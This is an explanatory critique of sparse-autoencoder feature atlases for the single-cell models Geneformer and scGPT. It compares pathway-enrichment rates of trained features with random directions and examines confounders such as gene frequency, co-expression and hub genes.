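Kendiukhov trained an autoencoder with 4,608 features on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and one with 2,048 features on each of scGPT's 12 layers. Each autoencoder keeps the 32 largest activations per token. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT activations from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. For each feature, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared the list with five databases: the Gene Ontology's biological processes, the pathway collections KEGG and Reactome, protein interactions from STRING, and regulatory links from TRRUST.

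The comparison uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a random list of $n$ genes contains at least $x$ members of a pathway. If $K$ of the $N$ background genes belong to the pathway,

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a pathway has 100 genes in a background of 10,000, a random list of 20 genes from that background contains 0.2 pathway members on average. It contains three or more about once in 1,000 draws, four or more about once in 25,000, and five or more about once in 800,000.

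Each feature is tested against many terms, so the atlas corrects the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches to 5%. If only one of 5,000 terms matches, it needs a p-value of at most 0.05/5,000, or 0.00001. An overlap of five genes with the pathway of 100 meets this threshold, as does an overlap of three genes with a pathway of 20. In the first case, 15 of the feature's top 20 genes are not in the pathway, and the F1 between list and pathway is only 0.08.

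The significance threshold loosens further when several terms match at once, because the procedure's cutoff for the second-smallest p-value is twice the cutoff for the smallest, the cutoff for the third-smallest is three times as large, and so on. Many Gene Ontology terms share most of their genes, so one small group of genes can match several terms. Annotated Geneformer features have about eight significant terms each.

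Some of the labels are convincing. One feature in the first layer responds most to CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, all active in dividing cells, and its label is the cell cycle. Another is labelled "B cell activation", with ARL6IP4, SQSTM1 and JAK1 listed as its top genes, but K562 cells are not B cells, and at least the last two genes have roles in many cell types. Both features count equally towards the 52.4%.

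If every gene were equally likely to appear in a feature's gene list, as Fisher's test assumes, chance couldn't explain a rate that high. At most about 5% of features would get a label, provided Kendiukhov corrected for multiple testing separately for each feature. But a model's units are more likely to pick some genes than others.

The choice of background genes also affects the result. Suppose three of a feature's top 20 genes come from a pathway of 100, all active in K562. The p-value is 0.00013 against the roughly 20,000 genes in the genome, but 0.0019, about 14 times larger, against the 8,000 genes that the cells express. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* therefore recommends using only the genes detected in the experiment as the background and always reporting it, but the atlas doesn't report its background.

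*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* gives an example from a study of obesity and liver ageing. An analysis of 657 genes found several enriched processes, but any list of genes expressed in liver would have produced the same processes when compared with the whole genome. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) found in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* that some software tools drop unannotated genes from the background, and that some correct for fewer tests than they ran.

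### The comparison with singular vectors

The atlas compares its Geneformer features with one other set of directions, the top 50 singular vectors of each layer. These are perpendicular axes chosen to capture as much of the activations' variation as possible. The atlas counts a feature as aligned if it has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of these vectors. Only 189 features (0.2%) are aligned, and 27 of those (14.3%) have an annotation, compared with 52.5% of the others. Kendiukhov concludes that standard linear methods miss nearly all of the biology in the model.

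The alignment figure can't support that conclusion. In Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with any given axis, so almost no random direction would be aligned either. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the random directions in their own models was aligned, and they call the result tautological.

Another weakness of the annotation figures is that they describe features near a singular vector, not the singular vectors themselves. A direct test would rank the genes along each singular vector and look for enriched pathways. Zhang and colleagues did this in scGPT with principal components, which are the singular vectors of centred activations. They found enrichment for 44.1% of the components, a higher share than for the autoencoder's trained features in either layer they examined.

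### Random directions in scGPT

Zhang and colleagues examined the published scGPT, pretrained on 33 million cells, and a six-layer transformer that they trained themselves on about 200,000 cells. They didn't run the comparison on Geneformer, so the atlas's higher figure of 52.4% still has no random baseline.

The researchers trained two autoencoders on every layer, each with 1,024 features, 32 of them active at a time. For the baseline, they drew 1,024 random directions, projected the activations onto them and set negative values to zero. They then tested the top genes of every feature and random direction against Gene Ontology and Reactome terms.

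| Model and layer | Trained features with an enriched term | Random directions with an enriched term | Features that recur in the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% | 4.59% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% | 2.83% |
| Own model, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 0.10% for the two layers |
| Own model, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% | 0.10% for the two layers |

In layer 6 of scGPT, the difference between trained features and random directions is small enough to be noise, at about 1.5 standard errors if the units were independent. In layer 12, random directions clearly match more often. The gap is much larger in the paper's own model, where random directions match three to four times as often as trained features.

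These autoencoders are smaller than the atlas's, with half as many features for scGPT, and they trained for about half as many steps. Poor training could lower their scores, especially if many features never fire, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many never fire. But poor training probably doesn't explain the scGPT result, because Kendiukhov's larger dictionaries had annotations for only 28.7 to 33.9% of features, depending on the layer, which is below both trained figures in the table. This is only a rough check, since the two studies used different databases.

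Zhang and colleagues don't state how many top genes they used or which background. Trained features and random directions went through the same test, so an overly broad background can't by itself favour either. But it would inflate the enrichment of any unit that ranks commonly detected genes highest, and random directions may do that more often than trained features. Zhang and colleagues mention gene shuffles matched for frequency and number of annotations in their methods, but don't report separate results for them in the supplementary tables.

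A random direction is also positive on roughly half of all tokens, whereas a trained feature fires on about 3%. Enrichment is computed only from the genes at the top of the list, so a trained feature doesn't score higher for being inactive elsewhere. F1 would be more likely to show any advantage that trained features have.

Trained features may also match a wider variety of pathways than random directions do. A thousand random directions could all match the same few prominent pathways, such as protein synthesis, while the trained features cover hundreds of different ones. In RumiFold, counting the concepts with their own feature led to a different conclusion from measuring the share of labelled features. Neither the atlas nor Zhang and colleagues compare how many distinct terms trained and random units cover, so the possibility remains open.

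### Do the features recur?

The last column of the table shows how many features have a near-copy in the second autoencoder, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Fewer than 5% do in scGPT, and about 0.1% do in the authors' own model. Both rates are still above chance, because two unrelated dictionaries of this size in 512 dimensions would have no pairs close to 0.9. A typical feature's best match would be around 0.14.

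Zhang and colleagues' cosine similarity threshold is strict. Gerasimov and colleagues used 0.7 in GPT-2, and about half of the features reappeared in nearly every run. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.85 would fail Zhang and colleagues' test but might share most of their top genes. Comparing the gene lists would show whether the biology recurs when the exact directions do not.

People use an atlas by looking up one feature and reading its label as a concept the model has, and a low recurrence rate matters most for this use. If a second autoencoder trained on the same activations doesn't contain that feature, the label may describe one of many ways to divide up the same information. The atlas reports only one fit for each layer and dataset.

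### How a random direction finds a pathway

It may seem strange that a direction chosen without looking at the data can pick out a pathway. The reason is that the direction isn't the only thing that determines the ranking. Let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_g$ be the average activation vector of gene $g$ over the cells where it appears. Before negative values are set to zero, the gene's average score on a random unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ is $s_g = \mathbf{d}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}_g$. Over many random directions in $n$ dimensions,

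$$\mathbb{E}[s_g s_h] = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}_g\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}_h}{n}$$

so the correlation between the scores of two genes equals the cosine similarity of their vectors. Genes that the model places close together rise and fall together on every random direction. When one of them reaches the top 20, its neighbours tend to come with it.

A rough calculation, using invented numbers that are not extreme, shows that this can produce rates like those in the table. Suppose there are 10,000 genes, and a pathway contains 80 of them, whose vectors have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8. At least five of the pathway's genes would rank in the top 20 on about 0.7% of random directions. For 80 unrelated genes, that would happen on fewer than one in a million directions. With sixty such independent pathways, about a third of random directions would match at least one.

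This also explains why single-cell models differ from protein models, where most labels depend on the surrounding residues. A gene's label is the same in every cell, and the enrichment test averages over cells before using the labels. The test therefore scores a fixed ranking of genes, and a unit can score well without using any information specific to the cell.

The comparison with words in untrained language models is close but not exact. A feature that detects only the word "vegetables" gets a good description, but if a feature detects only one gene, the other 19 places in its list would go to genes that hardly activate it. Enrichment needs a group of related genes, so although using genes as tokens makes a match possible, something must also put related genes in the same list.

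Gene frequency and co-expression are the likely sources of any enrichment in random directions. Some genes, including those for ribosomal proteins, are active in almost every cell, and others are active together in one cell type. Both patterns are already visible in the raw counts.

### Is it frequency and co-expression?

Zhang and colleagues found that their own transformers' predictions depend mostly on a few numbers per cell, the most important being how many genes were detected. They ranked genes by their response to these numbers and tested 1,801 gene sets for enrichment. None remained significant after they accounted for each gene's abundance and detection rate. Those rankings come from the model's outputs, however, and nobody has yet applied the same correction to the random directions.

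Co-expression seems to matter too. scGPT starts from a table with one learned vector per gene, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether genes with similar vectors share annotations. As a baseline, they built vectors without a neural network, from a table of how much more often each pair of genes appears in the same cells than expected by chance.

| How gene pairs are ranked | AUROC for a shared Gene Ontology process | AUROC for a shared Reactome pathway |
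|---|---|---|
| scGPT's gene vectors | 0.595 | 0.643 |
| Vectors from co-occurrence counts | 0.602 | 0.653 |

The simple counts do as well as scGPT. When the unrelated pairs had similar frequencies to the related ones, the scores fell to 0.563 and 0.567, so frequency explains only part of the signal. The best predictor by far was the two genes' total number of annotations, with an AUROC of 0.914, because a gene with hundreds of annotations shares at least one with almost any other well-studied gene. The same bias could favor any unit that ranks well-studied genes highly.

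The gene vectors in the authors' own transformers hardly moved from their random starting values during training, and similarity between them predicts shared Gene Ontology processes no better than chance (0.504). Yet 39% of random directions in the later layers match a pathway. The grouping of genes must therefore arise as the network processes the cell, probably because genes that appear in the same cells take in the same context and genes with similar expression levels receive similar input.

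If that is right, an untrained network should also show some enrichment, since random layers mix information between genes too. Zhang and colleagues included untrained networks in their dictionary comparisons, but the tables don't include enrichment shares for them. Those shares would help distinguish what scGPT learned in training from what was already in the expression data.

Evidence from outside interpretability supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026) builds a vocabulary for single-cell models in which one token can stand for a set of genes. Of 1,000 such sets, 20.10% match a Reactome pathway, compared with 3.87 to 4.83% when the gene labels are permuted within strata. Random sets drawn from the same neighbourhoods of the gene graph reach 17.05%. Choosing genes that are near each other in the graph therefore accounts for around four fifths of the gain over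 permuted labels, and the choice of specific genes within a neighbourhood accounts for the rest.

### Hub genes and genomic distance

Similar confounders affect other ways of reading biology out of these models. Attention weights determine how much each gene's vector draws on every other gene, and researchers have used them to infer which genes regulate which. Zhang and colleagues split the average attention between genes $i$ and $j$ into

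$$A_{ij} = m_i + m_j + R_{ij}$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ describe how much attention each gene is involved in overall, and only $R_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. They tested 715 regulatory pairs from TRRUST against other pairs with similar gene frequencies. The gene-level terms reached an AUROC of 0.80 in the best attention head. The pair-specific term had a median of only 0.51 to 0.53.

Counting how many TRRUST links each of the two genes has, without using a model, gave 0.996. A few regulators account for many of the known links, so knowing that a gene is a hub is nearly enough to predict whether a pair is in the database. The negative pairs were already matched for frequency, which shows that removing one confounder can leave a much larger one in place.

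This attention test covers only the authors' own transformers, but Kendiukhov found something similar in the pretrained Geneformer. In predicting which genes change when an experiment silences another gene, attention reached an AUROC of 0.704, about the same as ordinary correlation (0.703), while each candidate gene's variance alone reached 0.881. Variance contains no information about which gene was silenced, but it predicts well because some genes change in response to almost anything.

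The clearest example of matching is a study of enhancers by Zhang and colleagues. They used 14,734 enhancer-gene pairs from experiments that silenced the enhancer, which had a real effect on the gene in 661 pairs. They matched each of these 661 to other pairs in which the enhancer and gene are almost the same distance apart on the chromosome.

| Score for an enhancer–gene pair | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, matched for distance |
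|---|---|---|
| Closeness on the chromosome | 0.877 | 0.524 |
| Token similarity in ChromFound, a chromatin model | 0.868 | 0.533 |
| Activity-by-contact proxy | 0.918 | 0.735 |
| Chromatin activity | 0.782 | 0.798 |

Matching removes almost all of ChromFound's high score. The last row is a positive control, and it shows that the matched test can still detect a real signal. The enrichment comparison has no positive control, so we don't know how much better than random a good set of gene features could score.

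### Ablation and perturbation

Besides testing the atlas's features for enrichment, Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer uses them, by setting 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and measuring how the model's predictions changed. Predictions for genes in a feature's annotation changed more than those for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. For six of the 50 features, the factor exceeded 10.

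The atlas also reports that the average change was 23 times larger for annotated genes. A single feature for the mitotic spindle accounts for almost half of the average change, so the figure is less typical than it sounds.

A random direction might pass this test too. A feature gets its annotation from the genes on which it is most active, so removing it changes those genes' vectors the most. If a random direction is most active on ribosomal genes, removing it should also affect ribosomal genes more than other genes. The result shows that later layers use the information the feature carries. To show that the trained feature differs from a random direction, the experiment would need to compare it with random directions that have the same annotations and similar activation strengths.

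The same test found nothing in scGPT, where the median factor was 0.98 and none of the 50 features reached 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the experiment feeding the model an expression value of 1 for every gene instead of the real values. That may well be the reason, but scGPT, the only pretrained model with a random baseline, still has no evidence from ablation.

The perturbation test is the most demanding in the atlas because features must respond to a specific event rather than match a list of related genes. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which an experiment had silenced one of 100 genes. At least one feature changed for 92 of the genes. TRRUST lists known targets for 48 of the silenced genes, all transcription factors, and the features that changed matched those targets for only 3 of them.

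If each of the 48 factors had a 5% chance of a false match, chance alone would produce 2.4 matches on average. An autoencoder trained on a mixture of tissues matched slightly more factors, 5 of 48, but none of them was among the original three. This looks more like chance than evidence that the model represents particular regulators.

Features that group genes by co-expression would behave this way: they would have pathway labels and respond when a cell changes, without tracking which genes the silenced factor controls. However, the test had little power to detect such tracking, because it used 20 cells per silenced gene, only 2.5 features responded on average, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real targets.

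### What training still seems to add

Zhang and colleagues report some evidence that single-cell models learn more than simple baselines capture. scGPT's cell embeddings identify cell types better than a simple projection of which genes were detected, with a macro-averaged F1 (the average over cell types) of 0.81 against 0.67. They also tested a model of their own on simulated data with 40 planted regulators. Deleting a gene from the input and measuring the model's response separated the regulators from other genes with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for gene frequency. This advantage disappeared when expression levels carried no information about the regulators.

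By changing expression levels while keeping the same genes present, they also found trained features in versions of scGPT whose effects depend on how strongly a gene is expressed, not just on whether it was detected. Enrichment doesn't capture this dependence. The control was a set of 16 randomly chosen features, so it doesn't show whether random directions would behave the same way.

Trained features can be good even if their enrichment is low. A feature could represent one gene, a cell type or a technical property of the sample without having 20 genes from one pathway at the top of its gene list. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* finds both biological and technical signals in the features of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. In the atlas, 99% of the features in one scGPT layer are enriched for at least one of 56 cell types, although "at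 least one" is again a lenient criterion.

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* does report an enrichment advantage for trained features in another model, AIDO.Cell. The features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 12 with a small public dataset of blood cells. About 64% of them had a significant Gene Ontology annotation, compared with about 34% for the raw activations. Amplifying and suppressing a feature for antiviral defence also moved gene expression in opposite directions, as its label would predict.

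This doesn't necessarily contradict the scGPT result, because raw dimensions and random directions are different baselines. For example, a few dimensions with unusually large values could dominate many random directions, but they would make up only a small share of the raw dimensions. AIDO.Cell may also organise genes differently from scGPT. Scoring random directions in AIDO.Cell and raw dimensions in scGPT, with the same gene lists and background, would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or from the choice of baseline.
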